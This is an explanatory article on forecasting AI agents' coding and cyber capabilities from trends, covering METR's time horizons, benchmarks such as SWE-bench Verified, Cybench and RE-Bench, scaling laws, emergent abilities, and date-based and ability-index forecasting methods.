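# Forecasting AI agents' coding and cyber capabilities by extrapolating trends

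## What does it mean to forecast an agent's abilities from a trend?

Trend extrapolation is a method of forecasting what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do. A forecaster fits a curve to the results of successive AI models on a test, then extends it to estimate the result on a given date or when models will reach a given result. Researchers now apply the method to AI agents that write software or look for weaknesses in computer security, where a program can often check the work.

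The best-known example comes from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated the length of software task that the leading models could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They calculated that if the trend continues, the length will pass a month of human work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

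### Agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, called the scaffold, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results to it, so the model can work on a task over many steps without human help.

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, built a fairly simple agent of this kind. The model reads its memory and writes a response that includes one command, such as one to print a file. The scaffold runs the command on a Linux machine, captures the output and updates the memory, which holds the original instructions and the last three exchanges. This loop repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of steps. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who forecast the scores of coding and cyber agents, gave their models a command line, a Python shell and a file-editing tool. They stopped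 each attempt at 50 messages or 2 million tokens (a token is a short chunk of text, often part of a word).

### Three benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so the results of different models can be compared. Pimpale and colleagues made forecasts for three benchmarks. They wanted tasks that have economic value, require repeated interaction with a computer, and are hard to solve but easy to check.

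SWE-bench Verified measures how well agents repair existing software. The original version, introduced in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), contains 2,294 problems that users had reported in 12 open-source Python projects and that the projects' developers had since fixed. The agent receives the text of the report and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, and has to edit the code without seeing the tests that decide the outcome. Some of those tests failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it, so they check whether the problem is gone. Others passed both before and after the fix, and they check whether the edit broke something else. An edit counts as a solution only if it passes both kinds.

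One of the tasks concerns SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. A user reports that a function crashes on the expression 2x/(x − 1) because the code refers to a variable before giving it a value. The agent must find and fix the bug. The hidden test then runs the function on the same expression and checks that it returns the expression correctly.

In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the original set. It did not have an agent's tools, and a search program picked out files for it to read. Faulty tasks caused some of the failures. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, which left the 500 tasks of the Verified version. The developers judged that 196 of these would take a person under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. Even so, the research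 institute Epoch AI now rates this version "Flawed" on its benchmark page *SWE-bench Verified*.

RE-Bench covers machine-learning research engineering, which is part of the work of building AI models. It has only seven tasks, each eight hours long. Its scores are graded, and a score of 1 matches the human expert baseline. Agents can score higher, and Pimpale and colleagues set the ceiling at 1.67, the average of what the benchmark's designers thought achievable on each task. Kwa and colleagues include RE-Bench in a larger collection and give an example of an eight-hour task from that collection. The agent receives a Python program that tests stock-market trades on past data and has to make it 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips, while keeping all its functions. Solutions to tasks like this can vary in quality, which a pass-or-fail score would hide.

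Cybench tests computer security skills with 40 tasks that Zhang and colleagues took from four capture-the-flag competitions. Contestants in these competitions exploit a weakness in a program or server to obtain a hidden string, the "flag". In one task, the flag is behind a login page that uses one-time passwords. The agent gets a copy of the site's code and has to discover that the files expose a username and password and that the one-time password check is faulty. It then has to use both weaknesses against the running server, and it scores zero if it doesn't get the flag.

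Cybench's tasks come from competitions between human teams, so each task's difficulty can be measured by the time the fastest team took to solve it. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without hints, the agents tested in 2024 solved no task that had taken the fastest team longer than 11 minutes.

### The same model, different scores

A benchmark score depends on the scaffold as well as on the model. OpenAI cites GPT-4's results on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier selection of SWE-bench tasks. GPT-4 solved 2.7% of them with an early scaffold that only retrieved relevant text for the model, and 28.3% with a later scaffold, CodeR.

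Elicitation is researchers' term for the effort to get the best performance out of a model. It includes the choice of scaffold, the wording of the instructions and the token budget, meaning the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt. METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, fixes spurious failures, and only then runs each task in the main set six times. Public leaderboards are less uniform. The main Verified ranking on the SWE-bench website includes everything from simple loops to systems that make several attempts and review them, though the site has a separate view for comparing the models themselves. A curve through the top scores of such a ranking therefore reflects progress in both the models and the software around them. It may suit a forecaster who wants to predict what the best available system will do, but it is a poor guide to how fast the models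 are improving.

### What to measure and what to plot it against

Anyone who extends a trend has to decide what to measure, what to plot it against and which curve to fit.

The most obvious measure of an agent's ability is the share of tasks it solves, which cannot rise above 100%. When the best models all score close to that maximum, the benchmark no longer separates them, and researchers call it saturated. Many forecasters therefore prefer a measure with no upper limit. Pimpale and colleagues use a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. As in chess, the rating rises with each win. Other researchers combine each model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number, called a capability index.

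The seven-month doubling is in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that an agent should complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours. METR's tasks are also self-contained, and the people it times come to them with little background, so the agent could not necessarily do any two hours of a professional's day.

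A time horizon can in principle grow without limit, but the tasks used to estimate it are limited in length. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Similarly, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two models from 2026 succeed almost every time on AISI's longest cyber tasks, so these tests cannot measure the upper limit of the models' abilities.

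The horizontal axis is usually either training compute or the model's release date. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a developer can choose to buy more of it. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its compute, amount of training data, or size. In the standard form, described in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), the logarithm of a model's error falls in a straight line as the logarithm of compute rises, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by the same fraction.

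A time trend predicts performance from a model's release date, without specifying what causes the improvement. Pimpale and colleagues concede that there is "no inherent reason" for a date to influence performance, and treat it as a stand-in for growing compute and better algorithms together. They use it because developers no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models (those with the best results at the time of release), whereas release dates are public. But a time trend assumes that compute and algorithms will keep improving at their past pace. If developers stopped increasing compute, a forecaster using a scaling law could enter the new figure immediately, while a forecast based on release dates would keep rising until disappointing results lowered it.

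### Two curves

For quantities that lie between 0 and 1, such as a benchmark score or a chance of success, forecasters mostly use the logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and x can be any number. The curve is S-shaped, with p close to 0 when x is far below zero, exactly 0.5 when x is zero, and close to 1 when x is large. To forecast a score, forecasters assume that x rises linearly with the release date (or with compute, or with an Elo rating) and choose the slope and starting point that best fit the known scores.

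Equal steps in x can change the score by very different amounts. The score rises from 27% to 73% between x = −1 and x = 1, but only from 88% to 98% between x = 2 and x = 4. Near the top, a few faulty tasks can hide a large gain in ability, which is one reason saturated benchmarks are of little use for forecasting.

METR uses the logistic curve differently, fitting each model's chance of success against task length, with x falling as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which x reaches zero.

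The horizon itself has no maximum, and the usual curve for its growth over time is the exponential:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/D)

H0 is the horizon today, t is the time that passes and D is the doubling time. If today's horizon is 60 minutes and the doubling time is 7 months, the horizon doubles 12/7 times in a year and reaches about 197 minutes. With a doubling time of 4 months, it doubles three times and reaches 480 minutes. After two years, the horizons are roughly 11 hours and 64 hours, respectively. Neither value of D is far-fetched, as AISI puts the doubling time in METR's results since late 2024 at 4.2 months.

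The formula can also be used to estimate when agents will reach a given horizon. Going from one hour to 167 hours takes about 7.4 doublings, or 52 months at the slower rate and 30 at the faster. If METR's tasks overstated the models' abilities so much that the true horizon were ten times shorter, every date would slip by 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months at the slower rate. That delay is the same however distant the date, whereas the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the length of the forecast.

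The choice of an exponential is a judgement. METR reports that an exponential fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date). A logistic curve would allow for growth that levels off, but its early part looks just like an exponential. Since METR sees no slowdown in the data, tiny changes in the measurements would greatly change the estimated ceiling. That is a good reason not to fit a ceiling, but there may still be one.

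### From a fit to a forecast

A curve fitted to past results describes those results. It becomes a forecast when someone extends it and commits to a value or a date. AISI fits an exponential to its cyber results but adds that the curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". By contrast, Pimpale and colleagues forecast in early 2025 that by January 2026 agents with little elicitation would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified and the best agents 87%, which anyone can check against what happened. Ruan and colleagues preregistered their formulas, publishing them in advance and undertaking to report how well the formulas predict later models' performance.

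Waiting for new results is slow, so forecasters also backtest, which means they fit a method to early data only and score it on later data that already exist. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each formula to the oldest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and predicted the one after it, and so on. Some of these test periods lasted only two months, and the researchers say they have little evidence about longer ones. They also used the backtest to compare six methods, and a method that ranks near the top of such a comparison will tend to look a little better than it is.

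### Who uses such forecasts

Most users of these forecasts want advance warning. Kwa and colleagues note that many AI developers have committed to choosing a model's safeguards based on its measured capabilities, and safeguards take time to build. OpenAI lists forecasting among the purposes of the tests it runs under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. It adopted SWE-bench as one measure of models' ability to act on their own. AISI tracks the trend in cyber capabilities to help governments prepare, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses on their defences.

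Companies that have signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice discuss forecasting AI capabilities in a European Commission taskforce. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the taskforce's third meeting covered how to estimate when models might reach capability levels that pose risks to society at large. One proposal was to combine the companies' estimates into a single forecast for the industry.

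## Can training compute predict how an agent will score?

Training compute determines quite closely how well a model predicts text, but text prediction is much less closely related to success on long tasks. Developers decide how much compute to use before anyone can test the model, so if compute determined an agent's score, forecasters could work out future scores from developers' plans.

### From compute to loss

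In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Researchers measure its error by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 90% would have a loss of 0.11.

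Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more text. They trained over 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The models had between 70 million and just over 16 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The researchers then fitted a formula to the final losses:

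L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their runs. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, since text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Both shrink as N and D grow, but more and more slowly. If a were 0.3, for example, halving A/N^a would take ten times as many parameters.

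Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute needed to train a model with N parameters on D tokens is C ≈ 6ND. With fixed compute, a developer who wants a larger model must train it on less text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. With the exponents a and b both at 0.3, halving the avoidable part of the loss would take ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which is a hundred times the compute.

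"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated that the compute used to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, would be better spent on a model a quarter of the size and about four times as much text. To test this, the researchers trained such a model, Chinchilla. It beat Gopher on a large range of tasks, including by more than seven points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

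So two models with the same compute can have different losses, and developers now often depart from the best split on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train small models on far more text than the roughly 20 tokens per parameter in Hoffmann's rule, because small models are cheaper to run. When Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested compute as a predictor in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, they corrected for this by converting each model's compute into the smallest amount that would give the same loss under Hoffmann's formula.

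The formula describes Hoffmann's own models well, but a forecaster needs it to predict larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to the smaller runs in the same data and predicted the larger runs, and the errors grew with the gap in compute. Fitting a law to small models also requires training them carefully. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied the hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how strongly each batch of text changes the model. They saw no scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings per model size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. They warn that even then, extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

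### GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI used scaling laws to forecast some of GPT-4's results. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code with high accuracy by extrapolating from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

OpenAI then tried a coding test, HumanEval, which asks a model to write Python functions. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that work. OpenAI fitted this relation:

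−mean(log(pass rate)) = αC^(−k)

C is compute, and α and k are positive constants. The left side is zero when every attempt passes, so the formula predicts that the pass rate approaches 100% as compute grows. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The models used to fit the formula were trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI plotted, was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

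A factor of a thousand is a long way to extrapolate, and registering the predictions early makes the result more convincing. But OpenAI had trained all the models in similar ways, and the method only works for problems that the small models sometimes solve, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. Forecasters of new abilities care most about the problems that small models never solve. Each HumanEval problem also requires only a single function, whereas an agent that repairs a large codebase has to get many actions right in a row.

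### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, the agent gets each step right with the same probability p, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of success is then p^50. An agent that is 95% reliable per step completes the task 7.7% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable completes it 60.5% of the time.

| Reliability per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
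|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% |

Between the second and third rows, reliability per step rises by four percentage points and success on the long task rises by 53. Someone who recorded only the outcomes would see a model that nearly always fails, followed by one that usually succeeds. Small errors in forecasting reliability per step grow in the same way, so a forecaster who expects 97% when the true figure is 99% will predict a score of 22% instead of 60.5%.

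Real agents don't fit this model exactly. They can notice and fix a mistake, which makes long tasks easier than they appear in the table, and a misunderstanding at the start can spoil every later step. Still, smooth underlying progress can look like a jump in the score, and researchers have argued since 2022 about how many of the observed jumps have this cause.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

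Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of apparent jumps in ability. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On one test of adding three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 10^23. On Word in Context, a test of understanding word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing, but Google's PaLM did better at 2.5 × 10^24 operations.

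In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps come mainly from the scoring. Their argument applies the 50-step calculation to tokens. If an answer counts only when all n of its tokens are right, the score is roughly p^n, which can rise sharply while p improves smoothly. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the jump became a steady improvement. With more test questions, they also found that the small models, which had seemed unable to do the arithmetic, did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

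Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the models' loss on the correct answers fell while the scores stayed flat, but this did not let them predict when a score would start to rise. They also pointed out that jumps occur on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to get a long answer exactly right.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, concludes that the choice of scoring rule explains some reported cases of sudden improvement but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams with continuous measures, such as the probability a model gives to the correct option, and found that performance still rose sharply once the loss fell below a certain threshold.

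The dispute matters less for agents than it may seem. SWE-bench and Cybench give no credit for near misses, so agents' scores on them can jump even if Schaeffer and colleagues are entirely right. Their argument suggests tracking a smoother measure, such as how many steps an agent completes. But the forecaster then has to convert that measure back into a success rate, and the conversion turns small errors into large ones.

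### How often the laws fail

Scaling laws can fail to predict scores even on tasks without sudden jumps. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on 18 of them (39%) improved predictably as the loss, a measure of error in predicting text, fell. On the others, scores got worse, went up and down, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend. Small differences between experiments also mattered. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one research group's models improved predictably and another's didn't, although both groups had trained on the same collection of text. Among other differences, the groups gave their models different numbers of answers to choose from.

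The 39% figure is probably too pessimistic for agent benchmarks. Lourie and his co-authors examined each task separately, but an average over many tasks tends to be smoother. They also looked for a straight line after a simple transformation and counted S-shaped curves as hard to extrapolate, whereas people forecasting agent performance routinely fit such curves.

Such a law may also fail when extrapolated too far. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) used Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, to predict how often the model trained with the most compute would solve school maths problems. The forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of that model's compute. Predicting the share of problems it would solve at least once in 10,000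 attempts required models with about a thirtieth. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 extrapolated across a larger gap in compute, but it excluded the hardest problems.

Differences in training data also make prediction harder. In their work on small models, Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data. Companies train on different data, so a law that one company fits to its own models may not hold for another's.

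### Predicting agents from ordinary benchmarks

Ruan and colleagues tried to build a scaling law that works across developers. They say Owen had already fitted curves from compute to benchmark scores, pooling models from different developers even though some get more ability from the same compute. To deal with this, they related compute to a measure of general ability, and that measure to the final score.

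They took 77 open models from 21 families, where a family is a series of models of different sizes trained in a similar way. For each model they collected scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming. They then applied principal component analysis, a method that condenses many correlated numbers into a few weighted averages. A single average captured nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three captured about 97%. Within a family, each of these ability measures, S, rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

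S = θ log C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families because some families use compute more efficiently than others. The last step, from S to the score on a harder task, uses one logistic curve for all families.

The researchers fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and used them to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues labelled emergent, scores followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and the researchers could often predict where scores would rise using only models that did barely better than guessing. Predictions from compute alone were much less accurate. The formulas that Ruan and colleagues had published in advance also remained accurate on these tasks for newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

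They then studied AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of agent tasks. They held out the best 10% of models (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard) and accurately predicted their scores from much weaker models. The prediction weighted HumanEval performance heavily, so programming ability seems to matter for agents in general.

This is encouraging, but it rests on three scores from two models. None of the three predictions used training compute, which was unavailable for the proprietary models. Ruan and colleagues instead predicted the agent scores from ordinary benchmark results, which exist only after someone has built and tested the model. To forecast next year's agents this way, a forecaster must first predict next year's benchmark results.

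### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

The laws described so far apply to pretraining. Developers improve a model further afterwards, during post-training. One important post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This method suits coding well because a program can check the result.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models the pass rate during this kind of training with an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute:

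R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches as compute grows. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. For example, a model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and B = 1, reaches 40% at Cmid, 56% at ten times that compute and just under 60% at a hundred times.

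A long forecast depends heavily on the ceiling, which is hard to see early in training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the curve usually flattens only late in training, at more compute than most researchers can afford. Several groups therefore fit a straight line with no ceiling against the logarithm of compute. Both the curve and the line fit the existing data almost perfectly, so the data can't yet show which to trust at higher compute.

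Forecasts up to twice the compute were highly reliable in maths but varied more on coding and planning, which are closer to what agents do. Doubling is also a very small step compared with the thousandfold step in OpenAI's forecast. The 2025 work checked its curves on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, so a good fit doesn't establish that the same compute will bring similar gains on a different benchmark.

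### Why forecasters mostly gave up compute

Outsiders can't use training compute to predict an agent's score when the developer keeps the compute secret. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-4's training compute, citing competition and safety, in the same report that showed how well compute had predicted the model's results. For this reason, Pimpale and colleagues used release dates instead, which also predicted better than compute in their backtest.

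Even when outsiders can estimate a model's total training compute, it has become a weaker guide to how an agent will score, because developers can now gain a lot by focusing on post-training instead of building a bigger model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that earlier GPT models were each about a hundred times larger than the last. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations for pretraining. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which Transformer describes as the smaller model.

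A forecast based on total compute would have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. A better formula would treat pretraining and reinforcement learning separately, but an outsider would then need two undisclosed figures instead of one. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more again. Even then, total compute would predict scores as it did before only if the balance between the two kinds of training also stayed steady.

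Developers are better placed to make this prediction because they know how much compute they use and can train small models to test a scaling law. In 2023 OpenAI planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before it began training large models, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

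## How is a future benchmark score forecast from release dates?

A forecaster who doesn't know how much compute went into a model can still plot past scores against release dates and extend the curve. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods, three based on compute and three on release dates. They then used one of the date-based methods to forecast coding and cyber agents' scores.

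### From date to score

The one-step method fits a logistic curve directly to the scores:

score = logistic(ax + b)

Here logistic is the S-shaped curve introduced earlier, x is the release date, and a and b are the constants that bring the curve closest to the known scores.

Pimpale and colleagues fitted this curve only to frontier models. Across all models, release date is a poor predictor of score. Qwen2.5-72B and the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B, released within about a week of each other in September 2024, scored 56% and 17% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

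Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 50% to 70% in six months. A straight line would predict 90% six months later and then an impossible 110%. A logistic curve is straight on the logit scale, where a score p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks. On that scale, the score rises from 0 to about 0.85 in the first six months. A second equal rise gives 1.69, or a score of 84%, and a third gives 2.54, or 93%. Each rise multiplies the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks by 7/3.

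Small changes in the data can shift such a forecast by months. If the second score had been five points lower, at 65%, the next two forecast scores would be 78% and 87%, and the forecast date for reaching 90% would move from about 16 months after the first result to about 21. On a benchmark with 40 tasks, such as Cybench, five points is two tasks.

### Adding a measure of general ability

The two-step method first predicts a model's general ability z from its release date, then predicts the score from that ability:

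z = cx + d

score = logistic(gz + h)

The letters c, d, g and h are constants to estimate. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the first line to frontier models only. They fitted the second to all the models they had, because they expected weak and strong models to follow the same curve relating ability to score.

If you substitute the first formula into the second, you get a logistic curve in the release date again, with slope gc. The extra step therefore doesn't change the shape of the forecast, but it lets more data determine the slope. Models below the frontier help estimate how scores depend on ability, and models that nobody has run on the benchmark can help estimate how fast ability is growing.

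Two measures of general ability, the Chatbot Arena Elo rating and the first principal component (the main weighted average) of the models' benchmark scores, rose almost in a straight line with release date. The line accounted for more than 91% of the variation among frontier models.

Elo ratings are available for most well-known models and don't saturate, whereas the principal component stops being useful once models approach full marks on all the benchmarks it combines. But an Elo rating only measures a model relative to the others in the pool. A forecast rating of 1400 is therefore a prediction of how a future model would compare with those rated today, and all the ratings may shift before anyone builds it.

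### How well the methods did on past data

The backtest covered 38 models and six benchmarks. The table gives each method's error on frontier models, where an error of 0.10 means ten percentage points.

| Measure of general ability | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

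These are root-mean-square errors, the square root of the average squared miss, so a few large misses raise them a lot. The best method, which predicted a principal component from the release date and then the score from that component, was typically off by about eight points. Using the date alone was slightly worse than using compute alone.

Before testing the full methods, Pimpale and colleagues checked how well each quantity predicts a benchmark score when the quantity's value is already known. The error was 0.068 for the principal component, 0.080 for the Elo rating, 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for the release date. They left the target benchmark out of the principal component each time so that a score wasn't used to predict itself. The test included all models, not only those at the frontier, which helps explain why the release date predicted scores so poorly.

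The results support using a general measure, but the ranking of the methods is uncertain. Few of the 38 models were at the frontier, and the researchers warn that the errors for the full methods are likely to be noisy. There is no obvious reason why using Elo as an intermediate step should help so much when starting from a date and hurt so much when starting from compute, so a handful of models may account for both results.

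Some of the scores also look wrong. In the data, Qwen2.5-72B scores 1% on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition maths questions, while its predecessor Qwen2-72B scores 38%. The drop looks more like a scoring error than a loss of ability.

The larger problem is how much the backtest differs from the forecasts. The backtest used open models released over about 18 months, and some of its test windows lasted only two months, while the forecasts reached a year ahead and more. Its six benchmarks were mostly exam questions, maths problems and reasoning puzzles, which a model answers in text without tools. None required an agent to work through many steps. An error of eight or ten points in the backtest is therefore a poor guide to the likely error for agents a year later.

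### From questions to agents

For the agent forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo ratings. This combination came second in the backtest, but they chose it because almost every frontier model had an Elo rating, while many lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate the principal component.

The paper's own results show a weakness in using Chatbot Arena ratings to forecast agent performance. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same rating, 1285 and 1284. With the same scaffold, GPT-4o solved 21% of SWE-bench Verified and Claude solved 33%. On Cybench, they solved 12.5% and 20%. The ratings come from visitors' votes for the answers they prefer, and these votes evidently miss much of what makes a model useful as an agent.

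The known scores were also low. No model solved more than 20% of Cybench with the researchers' scaffold, so a forecast above 50% relied on a logistic curve fitted only to its bottom end, where it is nearly flat and many slopes fit about equally well.

Because scaffolds affect scores so much, the researchers made two forecasts for each of these benchmarks. For the low-elicitation forecast, they used only the results of running 17 models with one simple scaffold. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added results from public leaderboards, whose best entries use more computing power per task and instructions written for the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. The two forecast dates for reaching 90% on that benchmark were almost two years apart.

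The low-elicitation forecast underestimates the scores people can get with the best available agents. The slope of the high-elicitation forecast partly reflects people's growing effort on scaffolds for this benchmark, which may not keep growing at the same rate. On Cybench the two forecasts were much closer, probably because few people had tried to get high scores on it. For RE-Bench the researchers had only METR's results for eight models and made no high-elicitation forecast.

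Each of 10,000 random samples from the data gave a forecast date, and the spread of those dates was used to estimate the uncertainty. In every forecast, late surprises were more likely than early ones of the same size, because the waiting time is the distance to the target divided by the trend's slope, and a slope near zero puts the date very far away. For the date when agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, the 95% interval was nearly eight years wide.

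Resampling can't account for changes that are absent from the data. Progress in almost all the models in the study came from more and better pretraining, but OpenAI had just released o1, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Pimpale and colleagues warned that such models might lead to faster progress than even their high-elicitation forecasts predicted.

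### One scale for many benchmarks

The principal component needs scores for the same models on the same benchmarks, and old benchmarks saturate as new ones appear. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a measure that can do without a complete set of scores. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimated the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together:

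score of model m on benchmark b = logistic(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's ability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α_b is large if a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because a small gain in ability is then enough for a model to go from failing most of them to solving most of them. The approach resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different tests.

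An invented example with all slopes set to 1 shows how this links models that share no benchmark. Model A scores 27% on an easy benchmark, whose difficulty we set to 0. Model B scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. Model C scores 73% on the hard benchmark and has no score on the easy one. The easy benchmark puts A's ability at −1 and B's at 2. Given B's ability, its 27% on the hard benchmark means that benchmark's difficulty is 3. C's 73% then puts its ability at 4, five units above A's.

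A computer adjusts all the values at once until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would stretching the whole scale and shrinking the slopes to match. To set the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

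The method can handle saturation because each benchmark only has to separate models for a while. WinoGrande is probably too easy to distinguish o1 from the later o3, but harder benchmarks can, and models with scores on both old and new tests link them on a common scale. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is hard to estimate because few models do well on them, and Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates it.

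The calculation does not use release dates, so the roughly linear rise in frontier models' ability over time is a real finding.

### Growth per year and the forecast for 2028

Ho and colleagues measured growth of 0.55 units a year at the frontier, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). When they repeated the calculation 100 times with randomly chosen sets of benchmarks, the median was 0.54, so the result doesn't depend on one or two benchmarks.

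They also estimated that if training compute stopped rising, better algorithms alone would still add about 0.3 units a year, with estimates ranging from 0.1 to 0.5.

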